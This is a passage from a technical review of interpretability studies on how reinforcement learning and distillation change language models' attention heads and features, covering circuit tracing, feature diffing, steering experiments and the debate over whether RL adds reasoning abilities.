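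Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, treats the model as a network of nodes. Each attention head and each MLP is a node, and an edge runs from every node to each later node that reads its output from the residual stream. To find the edges that matter, the researchers give the model two versions of a prompt. In the "clean" version, the problem is followed by the opening of an answer in the model's own style. In the "corrupted" version, the opening comes from the model it is being compared with. For an edge from node u to node v, the score is

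(u's output on the clean prompt − u's output on the corrupted prompt) · (average gradient at v's input)

The gradient measures how much the model's prediction would change if v's input changed slightly. Park and colleagues averaged it over several steps between the corrupted and the clean prompt, because the effect of a small change can vary from step to step. The product estimates how much the prediction depends on the edge, and computing it takes far less computation than cutting every edge in turn. They kept the 5,000 highest-scoring edges, dropped those below a threshold, and treated the remaining edges as the circuit. They called a head "emergent" if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the base model's.

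The base model's circuit contained 56 heads, and SFT added 34. About half of these had appeared by step 100, and most were still in the circuit at the end. GRPO on the same data added 19, and a separate GRPO run on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, added 20. Under GRPO the number of new heads kept rising and falling, and heads that appeared early often dropped out later. The circuit at step 2,500 had only one new head, so the figure of 19 seems to include every new head that appeared at any point in the run. Comparing the base model with that checkpoint would have missed nearly all of them.

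The number of new heads under GRPO roughly followed the reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search in which GRPO tries out heads, keeps those that help and prunes the rest. But GRPO scores whole answers, not individual heads. The evidence for the link is also a visual match between two curves, which might have a common cause. For example, a change in the model's style of answering may affect its accuracy, and may also affect the circuit because the clean prompts contain that style.

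A broader problem is that the two kinds of model get different prompts. The base model's prompts begin with phrases such as "To solve this problem", while the reasoning models' prompts begin with phrases such as "Okay, so I have this problem". A head that helps to continue the second style would count as a new reasoning head even if it had nothing to do with mathematics.

The threshold may also exaggerate the turnover. A head whose edges score close to the cut-off can leave the circuit and return without changing much, just as features near the bottom of a top-50 list can. Park and colleagues checked their results with a continuous measure of each head's importance and found broadly the same heads. However, they averaged this measure over checkpoints, so it cannot confirm that heads came and went. The learning rate was also forty times higher for SFT than in the main GRPO run, a similar imbalance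 to that in Shi and colleagues' experiment.

In a repeat on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, SFT again accumulated heads, and GRPO heads again appeared and disappeared. But after step 500, GRPO activated many more heads than it had in the Qwen model, spread over the early and middle layers, which looked more like SFT. Park and colleagues hypothesize that Llama started with weaker mathematical skills, so RL had more to build. If they are right, RL changes only a few heads when the starting model can already do most of the task.

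### Removing and scaling the new heads

To test whether the new heads matter, Park and colleagues set the outputs of five to ten of them to zero in two of DeepSeek's distilled models. For comparison, they also removed heads found only in the base model's circuit and heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they multiplied the outputs of heads that had emerged under SFT or GRPO by 1.3 or 0.5. The table gives percentage scores on AIME 2024, AMC (an easier mathematics competition) and MATH.

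| Model | Intervention | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | None | 30.0 | 66.2 | – |
| | Reasoning heads removed | 26.6 | 59.0 | – |
| | Base-model heads removed | 30.0 | 53.0 | – |
| | TriviaQA heads removed | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 40.0 | 81.9 | – |
| | Reasoning heads removed | 53.3 | 78.3 | – |
| | Base-model heads removed | 53.3 | 83.1 | – |
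| | TriviaQA heads removed | 50.0 | 79.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | None | 13.3 | 38.5 | 56.0 |
| | SFT heads removed | 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| | SFT heads × 1.3 | 0.0 | 37.3 | 58.2 |
| | GRPO heads (GSM8K) × 1.3 | 3.3 | 30.1 | 60.2 |
| | GRPO heads (GSM8K) × 0.5 | 3.3 | 42.1 | 63.0 |

Removing the reasoning heads from the 1.5B distilled model lowered its AIME score from 30.0 to 26.6, which Park and colleagues present as evidence that the heads are functional. In the 7B model, the same procedure raised the score from 40.0 to 53.3. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the drop is one problem and the rise is four. A score of 40% on a test that short has a standard error of about nine points, so neither result is reliable. On AMC, removing the reasoning heads lowered the 1.5B model's score by 7 points, but removing the base-model heads lowered it by 13. Both models also learned by distillation, so their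 heads are not evidence about RL.

The collapse after removing the SFT heads is too large to be chance, but it may not show that SFT made these heads important. The scores without any intervention are those of the base model, so the researchers presumably removed the heads from the base model too. If so, the base model already depended on these heads before SFT, and they are new only in the sense that they had not passed the threshold for its circuit. The collapse is also weak evidence that the heads have a special role in reasoning, since removing the TriviaQA heads reduced the 1.5B distilled model's score to zero as well.

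The results for the GRPO heads are hard to reconcile with a simple account in which these heads carry the ability. Strengthening or weakening them cut the AIME score from 13.3 to 3.3, or from four problems to one. Both changes raised the MATH score, and weakening raised it more. Perhaps, as Park and colleagues suggest, the heads work best at their original strength on some problems and interfere on others. Or any moderate disturbance may shift a small model's scores by this much. Scaling an equal number of random heads would help distinguish these explanations.

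Setting a head's output to zero is a crude test, because it also removes any constant output that later layers depend on. A gentler method replaces the head's output with its average. When Park and colleagues did this to five reasoning heads in the 1.5B distilled model, the AMC score fell from about 60 to about 50, and doing it to five base-model heads lowered the score by the same amount. They used zeros because, they argue, a suitable average is hard to define for open-ended mathematics problems. They claim only that a large drop in score shows the model needs the heads when their output is removed completely.

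The RL runs also produced little improvement that could be attributed to the heads. Training on GSM8K raised the AIME score from 13.3 to about 20, or two more problems solved, and the MATH score from 56 to about 67. Both scores peaked in the first 200 steps and later lost part of the gain. The study gives good reason to track attention heads during RL, but it doesn't establish that the heads it found cause the gains.

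Park and colleagues did not use feature dictionaries to follow training because each checkpoint would have needed its own SAE. They used ready-made SAEs for one comparison, between Llama-3.1-8B and the version distilled from R1. The two dictionaries had different features, so they could compare only the total importance of each type of component in each layer. Attention in the first layer gained importance, as did residual-stream features in the middle and late layers. This was again a distilled model, but the result suggests that attention and features can change together.

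### Stronger and more varied connections

Another circuit study averages over all of a model's connections instead of picking out heads. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, compared four public models of about 7 billion parameters before and after a final stage of training. Two were trained with GRPO in that stage, and a third with PPO, an older RL algorithm from which GRPO derives. The fourth was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. All four had already been through SFT.

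Zhang and colleagues estimated each connection's importance by multiplying the signal it carries by the gradient of the model's loss on its own answer. They then computed three statistics from these scores. Activation intensity is the average size of the scores. Information complexity is the entropy of their distribution, which is higher when the scores are more varied. Kurtosis is high when a few extreme connections dominate.

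After GRPO or PPO, intensity and complexity mostly rose and kurtosis fell. Over the first half of an average-length answer, intensity rose by 2% to 20% in the DeepSeek-Math and Mistral models, depending on the dataset. For DeepSeek-Math on the MATH problems, kurtosis fell from 303 to 189. The exceptions came mainly from analyses of only the first few percent of the answer. On the College Math dataset, for example, intensity in DeepSeek-Math fell at three of the four lengths tested. After DPO, intensity hardly changed or fell slightly, although kurtosis still dropped.

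Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling. A model under RL trains on many different answers of its own, which they think activates little-used pathways, while DPO uses a more static set of answers. They also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, during RL and report that the results fitted this explanation.

This need not contradict the claim that GRPO makes a few targeted edits. Park and colleagues counted heads that crossed a threshold, while Zhang and colleagues averaged over all connections, and a small increase across thousands of connections might not push many heads over a threshold. The averages are also a poor measure of changes in attention, because each node is a whole attention or MLP block, so they may not change when a head switches from one token to another. A connection's score can also rise because the loss has become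 more sensitive to it, even if the signal is no stronger.

Another limit is that Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that both versions of a model answered correctly, to make the comparison fair. The results therefore show how RL changes the way a model solves problems it could already solve, but exclude problems it could solve only after RL, which matter most for finding new abilities.

### Heads that read an empty think block

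The most carefully controlled evidence that RL can act through a few heads comes from models with two modes. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. In think mode, these models write a long chain of reasoning between an opening and a closing marker before they answer. In no-think mode, the chat template supplies both markers with only a blank line between them, and the model answers as if its reasoning were finished. This empty four-token think block is the only difference between the two prompts.

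Zhu and colleagues used GRPO to train the models on competition mathematics in no-think mode. On 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, the 8B model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. Its average answer grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" rose from 1.3 to 13 per answer. Before this training, the model already scored 74% in think mode. The researchers suspected that RL had mostly caused the model to use its think-mode behavior in no-think mode.

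They tested this by multiplying the weight change from RL by up to five and running the resulting models without further training. Accuracy reached 72% when the change was tripled, and it did not exceed think mode's 74% at any setting. With the change tripled, about half of the answers contained the marker that closes a think block, although no block was open. The original model never wrote this marker in 1,260 no-think answers. Across all the modified models, the marker typically came 91% of the way through the answer, close to the 92% seen in think mode.

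Next, the researchers looked for the heads involved. To measure how close a model was to think mode, they had the original model read the same text in both modes and took the average difference in the residual stream at the middle layer. On this scale, 0 is the original no-think mode and 1 is a shift as large as the difference between the modes. RL moved the 8B model to 0.56, the 4B model to 0.40 and the 1.7B model to 0.21.

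About 90% of the heads in the original models gave less than 1% of their attention to the empty think block, and only five to seven heads in each model gave it 10% or more. Zhu and colleagues then used attention knockout, which zeroes the answer's attention to the block in chosen heads and redistributes it among the other tokens. Knocking out all heads in the original 8B model moved it to 1.11 on the scale, about the same as deleting the block from the prompt (1.03). Knocking out only the 5% of heads that attended most to the block moved it to 0.78, while knocking out the same number of random heads moved it to 0.03. The smaller models gave similar results, with 0.88 and 0.66 for the selected heads and no more than 0.04 for random ones.

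The knockout shows how the original model recognizes no-think mode. To connect this to RL, the researchers replaced the output of one head at a time in the original model with the output of the same head in the RL-trained model, on the same text. In the 8B model, replacing only head 19 of layer 18 produced 44% of the shift caused by RL. The head with the same number produced 37% in the 4B model, and a different head produced 54% in the 1.7B model. The researchers had ranked the heads on 30 texts, and on the other 60 the figures were 44%, 37% and 56%, respectively. In every model, the three heads with the largest effects were among the 5% that attended most to the empty block. On average, only 0.1 of three randomly chosen heads would be in that 5%.

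These percentages are not shares of a total, because the effects of all the heads tested add up to 2.5 times the whole shift in the 8B model and to a negative number in the 1.7B model. The experiment replaced each head's output, which can change because the head attends less to the block, as in the example of features A and B, or because it copies something different from the same tokens. Zhu and colleagues report attention to the block only for the original models, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from changes in attention.

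The effect passes through attention heads, but it is visible in the residual stream. At each layer, Zhu and colleagues identified the eight directions that best separated think mode from no-think mode in the original model. While the RL-trained 8B model wrote its answers, they kept resetting its activations along these directions to the original model's values. Accuracy fell from 41.1% to 24.4%. The original model's accuracy was 18.9%, so resetting removed 75% of the gain from RL. Resetting the eight directions along which activations vary most removed 22% of the gain, and resetting eight random directions removed none. Giving the original model the RL-trained model's values along the directions separating the two modes raised its accuracy to 30.0%.

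A feature diff could therefore have found a trace of this change, even though a dictionary cannot represent the attention patterns behind it. The trace might have been hard to find, however. Resetting a single direction, the average difference between the modes, removed only 22% of the gain, so a dictionary would probably have spread the change over several features. Zhu and colleagues also knew which contrast to look for because they built their directions by comparing the two modes, whereas an auditor who starts with an unlabelled list of features would not.

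In an additional experiment, the researchers applied only part of the RL update to the 8B model and measured its accuracy, which was 18.9% without the update and 43.1% with all of it. Accuracy was 25.0% with only the changes to the matrices that write into the residual stream. It was 34.3% with only the changes to the other matrices, including queries and keys, so about two thirds of the gain remained without any change to the matrices that write into the stream. But this second group also includes the value matrices, which determine what a head copies, and the input matrices of the MLPs, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of attention patterns from theirs.

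The reward checked only final answers, so Zhu and colleagues also asked why GRPO would push a model towards think mode. They sampled 20 answers to each of 256 training questions from the original 8B model. Correct answers resembled think mode slightly more than wrong answers to the same question. A single GRPO update computed from these answers moved the model towards think mode by 0.0075 on the scale. When they shuffled the credit among the answers to each question, the update moved the model slightly away from think mode.

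The responsible heads were easier to find in this case because the models already had a second, stronger mode controlled by four known tokens, so the researchers knew where to look. When RL teaches a model to check its work or use a new tool, there may be no single block of tokens that controls the behaviour, and the relevant heads may attend to different places in every problem.

### Explaining attention scores with features

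Features can help to explain attention even though a dictionary leaves the patterns out. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, showed how to break an attention score down into contributions from pairs of features. The score depends on the residual stream at two positions, the current token and the earlier one, and an SAE describes each as a sum of features. Multiplying the two sums out gives

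score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢᵀ W dⱼ) + remaining terms

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i at the current token, gⱼ is the strength of feature j at the earlier token, and dᵢ and dⱼ are the directions of the two features. W combines the head's query and key matrices. The remaining terms cover constants and the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

In the word-problem example, suppose the current token has a feature for "about to write a number" with strength 1. Its pairing with feature A contributes 0 to the attention score before RL and 4 afterwards, while its pairing with feature B contributes 2 both times. The three features stay the same, and only the contribution from the pairing with feature A changes.

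Kamath and colleagues developed the method because Anthropic's earlier attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a single prompt, took attention patterns as given. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with "B", the graph showed that the answer came from the "B" token among the options, but not why the model attended to that option rather than another. Breaking down the attention scores showed that the heads responsible attended more to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and that this preference was stronger when the prompt called for a choice. When the researchers suppressed this feature on option B and added it to another option, the model's answer changed accordingly.

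Another of their examples involves a simple form of checking. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that led to the answer received strong input from the token "banana", but the features on that token did not explain why the answers differed. The difference came from the heads that carried the input. One group of heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another group did so when it did not. When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" only in the features that these heads used for their queries, the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped to distinguish correct from incorrect sums. If RL strengthened such heads, a model could become better at spotting errors while the features on the tokens it checks stayed the same.

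*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) also connects attention to features. Its method identifies low-dimensional signals that the model writes into tokens and that later determine where heads attend.

Kamath and colleagues analysed one model at a time. To compare two models with their method, researchers could train a crosscoder on both, use each model's own query and key matrices to compute the contribution of each feature pair, and subtract one model's results from the other's. With 50 active features at each position, there are 2,500 pairs for every head and every pair of tokens, so researchers would first need to narrow down the heads, perhaps by patching them one at a time as Zhu and colleagues did.

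Scores also explain only part of an attention pattern. Softmax normalises scores across tokens, so a head may attend more to one token because the score of another has fallen. Kamath and colleagues can see such effects in their data but have to find them by hand. In many models, the scores also depend on token position in a way that the features do not capture. Interventions can understate what a head does, because other heads compensate when it stops attending. In one experiment, the researchers had to intervene on between 3% and 10% of all heads to change the model's behaviour, but on fewer than half as many when they held the attention patterns of the other heads fixed.

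## Reasoning models that use the base model's existing abilities

RL could also leave few new features because it mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. A base model may be able to check a calculation or try a different approach, yet rarely do either when it would help. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on "thinking models", which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In the paper's method, constructive model diffing, researchers guess what the difference between two models consists of, rather than listing what differs. They then add those parts to the base model and measure how much of the trained model's accuracy this recovers.

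### Building a hybrid model

The method needs a list of the kinds of reasoning step a thinking model takes. Venhoff and colleagues got this list from an SAE with an unusually small dictionary. They had each thinking model answer questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam that covers many subjects. They then split the reasoning into sentences and averaged the activations over each sentence. The SAE had between 5 and 50 features, and at most three could be active in any sentence, so each feature had to cover a broad type of step. A language model then named the features from example sentences. After comparing lists of different sizes, the researchers settled on 5 to 15 categories per model, such as "problem decomposition", "performing calculations" and "answer declarations".

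Small dictionaries are more stable than large ones. When the researchers retrained one 15-feature SAE from five random starts, 93% of the features matched between runs on average. A person labelled the same 15 categories without seeing the language model's labels. The two sets of labels agreed fully on eight categories and partly on six.

These features describe the thinking model. To test whether the base model could take the same steps, the researchers ran it on the thinking model's reasoning and noted each token where it would have predicted a different one. The SAE assigned each of these tokens to a category. The researchers then trained one steering vector per category, together with a small network that sets the vector's strength, to make the base model predict the thinking model's token.

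The hybrid model writes its answer with the base model's weights while the thinking model reads along. Wherever the two models predict the same next token, the hybrid writes it. Where they disagree, the strongest SAE feature in the thinking model selects a category, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activations before the base model writes the token. The score is the share of the accuracy gap that this closes:

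share recovered = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

### RL-trained and distilled models

Venhoff and colleagues tested nine thinking models on three sets of mathematics problems. Four were Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, whose developers applied RL directly to base models. The hybrids for these four recovered 76% of the gap on average and steered only 5% to 12% of tokens. For four of DeepSeek's distilled models, the paper reports that the hybrids recovered an average of 11%. That figure matches the results on GSM8K and MATH500 alone, and including the third set of problems lowers it to about 8%. The hybrid for QwQ-32B, which learned from worked examples before RL, recovered about 20%.

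The cleanest comparison is between three thinking models built on the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives percentages on MATH500.

| Thinking model | Training | Base accuracy | Hybrid accuracy | Thinking accuracy | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | RL | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60 | 12 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15 | 23 |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14 | 23 |

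The researchers conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas distillation adds new ones. They concede that weaknesses in how they trained the vectors could also explain the low figures for distilled models. Another possible explanation is that distillation taught these models facts and techniques that a few steering vectors could not supply.

The hybrids recovered a smaller share of RL's gains in the larger models. On MATH500, RL added 9 points to the 0.5B model's score, and the hybrid recovered nearly all of them. RL added 24 points to the 7B model's score and 35 to the 32B model's, but their hybrids fell 12 and 14 points short of the RL models. The 76% average therefore depends partly on small models that had gained little from RL.

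Four ablations on the 1.5B and 32B ORZ models tested whether each part of the construction was necessary. The full version recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing a random category at each disagreement reduced this to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the trained vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrids worse than the base models, and randomizing both the vectors and the categories recovered none of the gap. Timing also mattered, since steering at random positions left the 1.5B hybrid slightly worse than its base, though the 32B hybrid still recovered 28% of the gap.

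Two features of the set-up probably inflate the recovered share. The prompts for the thinking models asked them to reason step by step, while the base and hybrid models received only the question. Venhoff and colleagues did this so that any reasoning in the hybrid would come from steering, but the gap therefore includes whatever a better prompt would have added. In the 0.5B hybrid, about 30% of the steered tokens belonged to "answer declarations", so part of its gain may come from finishing with a clear answer.

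The thinking model also helps the hybrid by marking every token where it would write something different from the base model. Suppose the base model is about to write 54 and the thinking model would write 56. The hybrid steers at this token, and a push away from the base model's preferred token may be enough to produce 56. Venhoff and colleagues argue that a handful of vectors, applied occasionally, cannot encode correct answers. The failure of random vectors shows that the direction of the push matters, but a more direct control would be to have the base model write its second most likely token, without steering, wherever the two models differ.

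### Could a rule for timing be a feature?

Venhoff and colleagues developed their method because they doubt that a crosscoder could find this kind of change. They argue that a rule that coordinates several mechanisms over a long chain of reasoning is difficult to break down into individual features, while crosscoders rely on the assumption that linear features can explain the difference between two models.

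A small example shows where this argument holds. Suppose a model should backtrack when its last step contains a mistake and it has not yet given a final answer. Let m and u be the strengths of features for these two conditions, each 0 or 1. One unit in an MLP can implement the rule:

strength of "backtrack" = max(0, m + u − t)

With a threshold t of 2.5, the unit never fires. If RL lowers the threshold to 1.5, the unit fires at strength 0.5 when both conditions hold and does not fire otherwise. The rule is in the MLP's weights, and no direction in the residual stream represents it. But its inputs and output are ordinary features, and the output appears in the stream whenever the rule applies.

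If the base model already backtracks in other situations, decoder norms would probably miss this change, as in the word-problem example. Activation strengths could reveal it, and researchers could infer the condition from the passages where the two models differ. But if nothing else in the base model writes in the "backtrack" direction, the feature would look specific to the RL-trained model.

The hybrid relies on such features to choose each category. It uses the strongest feature of an SAE on the thinking model's activations, and most of the recovery disappears when the choice is random. Part of what the thinking model has learned about timing is therefore available as a linear feature when it is needed. The hybrid decides whether to steer at all by comparing the two models' predictions, and the experiment does not reduce that decision to a feature.

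It is also unclear whether only the thinking model has these features. None of the four ablations tests selecting the category from the base model's own activations. If this worked equally well, the base model would already represent which kind of step comes next, and RL would only have connected this information to the output.

The argument against linear features is stronger for rules with many conditions. A plan that depends on the whole solution so far might involve hundreds of units with small effects, spread across many layers, and attention heads that gather the conditions from earlier tokens. A dictionary could contain every output of such a rule and still give little idea of how those outputs fit together.

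### Does RL add abilities or make existing ones more likely?

The 76% recovery fits one side of a wider dispute over what RL does. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with RL-trained versions on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p per attempt, the expected value is

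pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After RL, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, RL raises the average success rate from 5% to 45%. With 100 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the RL-trained model solves only one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models from the Qwen and Llama families, including models trained by RL on programming, where passing the tests by luck is nearly impossible. RL-trained models did better with a few attempts per problem, but base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32B base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. Unlike RL, distillation extended the range of problems a model could solve. *Reinforcement Learning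 vs. Distillation* (2025) reproduced the RL result on two smaller Qwen2.5 models.

One objection is that a model given enough attempts may reach a correct number by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's correct answers to the 25 GSM8K problems it solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of those problems, at least one answer contained valid reasoning.

NVIDIA replies that the RL runs were too short. Its post on ProRL v2, a method for prolonged training, reports sustained gains in both first-attempt accuracy and pass@k on mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. But a later NVIDIA post, *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, reports that after thousands of steps the gains shrank and performance sometimes began to decline. Both posts describe NVIDIA's own methods, and the later one introduces BroRL as a replacement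 for ProRL.

### Teaching a model to combine skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that the tests used by Yue and colleagues leave little for a model to learn from RL, because the base models could already solve most of the problems with enough attempts. They designed a task that no model could have seen in pretraining. It uses 25 functions with meaningless names, such as func_16, that each alter a string of characters. A Level 1 problem applies one function, a Level 2 problem applies one function to the result of another, and so on.

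Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned the individual functions through rejection fine-tuning, in which a model is trained on its own correct answers. The definitions were visible while the model produced these answers but hidden during the fine-tuning, so it had to memorize what each function did. Copies of this model were then trained with GRPO on problems that showed only the function names. Some functions were kept out of the RL problems and reserved for testing.

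A copy of the model trained by RL on single functions reached about 90% on Level 1 but stayed below 25% on Level 2 and near zero on higher levels. RL on Level 2 problems raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on Level 3, and from 1% to 15% on Level 4. Rejection fine-tuning on the same Level 2 problems never exceeded 2.6% on Level 3. RL on the string problems also raised accuracy to 35% on unseen three-step problems in Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, but only when the model had already learned Countdown's basic operations. On the hardest string problems, where the starting model's pass@k was close to zero, RL raised it substantially, a result that Yue and colleagues did not see.

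Other experiments also suggest that models learn to combine skills only if the training problems require it. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models by RL on separate mathematical skills, and in almost all cases they could not solve problems that needed two of these skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks helped with the individual skills, but training on individual skills did not reliably prepare models for the combined tasks. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represented each solution to a Countdown problem as a tree of operations and found that RL-trained models could solve problems whose tree shapes had not appeared in training. The models learned balanced trees before lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes remained difficult.

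It is less certain that RL can teach a model to combine skills when it has seen no examples of combining them. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this with chains of short algebra problems, where each answer feeds into the next. RL on chains of three to five parts worked well if the earlier SFT data included some two-part chains. Without them, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately. The paper notes that this result is in tension with the string experiment. One possible explanation is that Llama had already been trained on a lot of code in which one function call contains another. RL would then have taught it to apply a familiar pattern to new functions.

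*Composition-RL* (2026) applies the idea to more ordinary mathematics by joining existing problems so that the answer to one appears in the next. Adding two-problem chains to RL training raised a 4B model's accuracy on three-problem chains from 40% to 69%, and a 30B model's from 58% to 78%. These models could already solve many of the chains after ordinary RL, so the gains are consistent with both sides of the dispute.

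### What a feature diff should find

These papers mostly measure models' answers, but their accounts of RL imply different results for a feature diff, which the table lists.

| What RL does | Decoder norms | Activation strengths | Steering the base model with its own features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes existing abilities more likely | Relative norms mostly near 0.5 | Existing features fire more often or at different moments | Recovers much of the gain |
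| Combines known skills | Mostly near 0.5, perhaps with a few new features for intermediate results | Existing features occur together in new combinations | Recovers little unless several features are set in the right order |
| Adds new components | Some relative norms near 1 | New features fire where the base model has no equivalent | Recovers little |

Shi and colleagues found few RL-specific features, which fits the first two accounts equally well. Steering could distinguish between these accounts, but the hybrid model's vectors are imperfect evidence because Venhoff and colleagues trained them to produce the thinking model's tokens. Training can find a direction that has the desired effect even if the base model never uses it.

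The distinction is also less clear when models reason in writing. A model that writes out the inner string before applying the outer function doesn't have to combine the two functions in its activations. It only has to apply the inner function first and copy the result. Yuan and colleagues found that, after RL on Level 2, the model ignored or misread the nesting much less often, and 55% of its remaining failures were mistakes about single functions. This is consistent with the model having learned to take the steps in the right order. Measured by pass@k, that is a new ability, but inside the network it could be a small change in when the model applies each function, or in which tokens the attention heads read. The string task would be a good place to run a diff, since the researchers know exactly which skills the model had before RL.

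### Features that describe computation

If a rule for timing is in the MLP weights, a dictionary that describes what the MLPs do may represent it better than one that describes the residual stream. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, trained such a dictionary on the change between two models. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input. Their adapter T runs alongside the base model's MLP at each layer and learns only what fine-tuning changed:

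base MLP(x) + T(x) ≈ fine-tuned MLP(x)

Each feature in the adapter detects one direction in the input and adds another to the output. This is the same form as the backtracking unit above, so a simple rule could be a single feature.

The models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so the results concern distillation, not RL. The adapter takes its attention weights from the distilled model and does not explain how attention changed. To test those changes alone, Hu and colleagues combined the distilled model's attention with the base model's MLPs. This hybrid wrote short answers and showed little sign of the distilled model's reasoning, although its accuracy rose moderately on some mathematics tests. The new attention was therefore not enough to produce that reasoning, but it may have been necessary. Combining the base model's attention with the distilled model's MLPs would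 test that.

With the adapters added, the hybrid wrote answers as long as the distilled model's and typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gain. On average, only 0.1 to 10 features were active per token in each layer. Hu and colleagues had a language model sort 7,000 of the features in one adapter. About 48% looked like those of any language model, 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science or code, and only 8.6% were directly related to reasoning behaviour. Hu and colleagues infer that much of what this model learned may be subject knowledge. That would help explain why Venhoff and colleagues recovered so little of the gain in distilled models.

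Hu and colleagues then looked for the features that make the model write hesitation words such as "wait". In one example, the model had reached the correct answer, 70, and then wrote "Wait". They traced the influences on this word and found one group of features that directly promotes hesitation words and another that responds only to formatting tokens at fixed positions in the prompt. They found no meaningful influence from the token "70" and no adapter features for checking the answer or expressing doubt.

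Across the whole adapter, 4,812 features promoted hesitation words and 811 responded to the formatting tokens, together 2.4% of the total. Removing both groups cut the rate of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and more than halved the length of the answers. Accuracy fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025 but did not change on the other three benchmarks. Adding only these features to the hybrid raised its rate of "wait" from almost zero to 8.2 per thousand tokens, above the full adapter's rate, though neither group had much effect alone.

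A decision about timing can therefore show up in sparse features, though here it took thousands. The decision was also cruder than the word "wait" suggests, since the model seemed to hesitate partly in response to the prompt's format. The base model may contribute more than this analysis shows. Most of the information the hesitation features used did not come from other adapter features. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the hesitation features reuse the base model's representations.

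### Features active before "wait"

A crosscoder can approach the same behaviour from the residual stream. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, trained one with 32,768 features on Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, another distilled model. They cut 620 pieces of reasoning off just before the first "wait" and estimated how much each feature contributed to the probability of that word:

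contribution of feature i ≈ fᵢ × (dᵢ · g)

Here fᵢ is the feature's strength at the last token, dᵢ is its direction in the distilled model, and g is the gradient of the probability of "wait" with respect to the activations. The researchers kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

Many of the features that promoted "wait", and many that suppressed it, were shared with the base model. The features specific to the distilled model more often suppressed "wait" than promoted it. Troitskii and colleagues warn readers not to rely heavily on this classification of features as shared or specific, because the crosscoder used the L1 penalty and Minder and colleagues found faults in that method.

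The features that promoted "wait" were mostly active during backtracking, and strengthening them often made the model repeat the word over and over. The features that suppressed it were more varied. Some were active where the model finished its reasoning or returned to an earlier step, and steering with them could make it go back to its original approach, express uncertainty or give its final answer. This suggests that just before the model takes its next step, the residual stream contains features for several possible steps, including alternatives to "wait".

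The evidence that these features matter for solving problems is weaker. The researchers tested all 100 features on a single puzzle about prime numbers, then tested four of them on 100 problems from MATH500. The model solved 81 problems without steering. Steering separately with three features that suppressed "wait" gave scores of 79, 81 and 84, while steering with one that promoted it reduced the score to 61. All four made the answers longer, by 21% to 45%. The features can change how the model approaches a problem, but none of these tests shows that using them at better moments makes it more accurate.

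## Tool use traced to one crosscoder feature

The strongest result for feature-level diffing after RL comes from a model that learned to call tools. A tool call is a short piece of structured text, such as the name of a weather service and a city, that software executes, returning the result to the model. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that RL had trained to write such calls. They report that amplifying a single feature was enough to make their model call tools far more often, whereas Hu and colleagues needed thousands of features to control the word "wait" in a distilled model.

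### The trained model and its dictionaries

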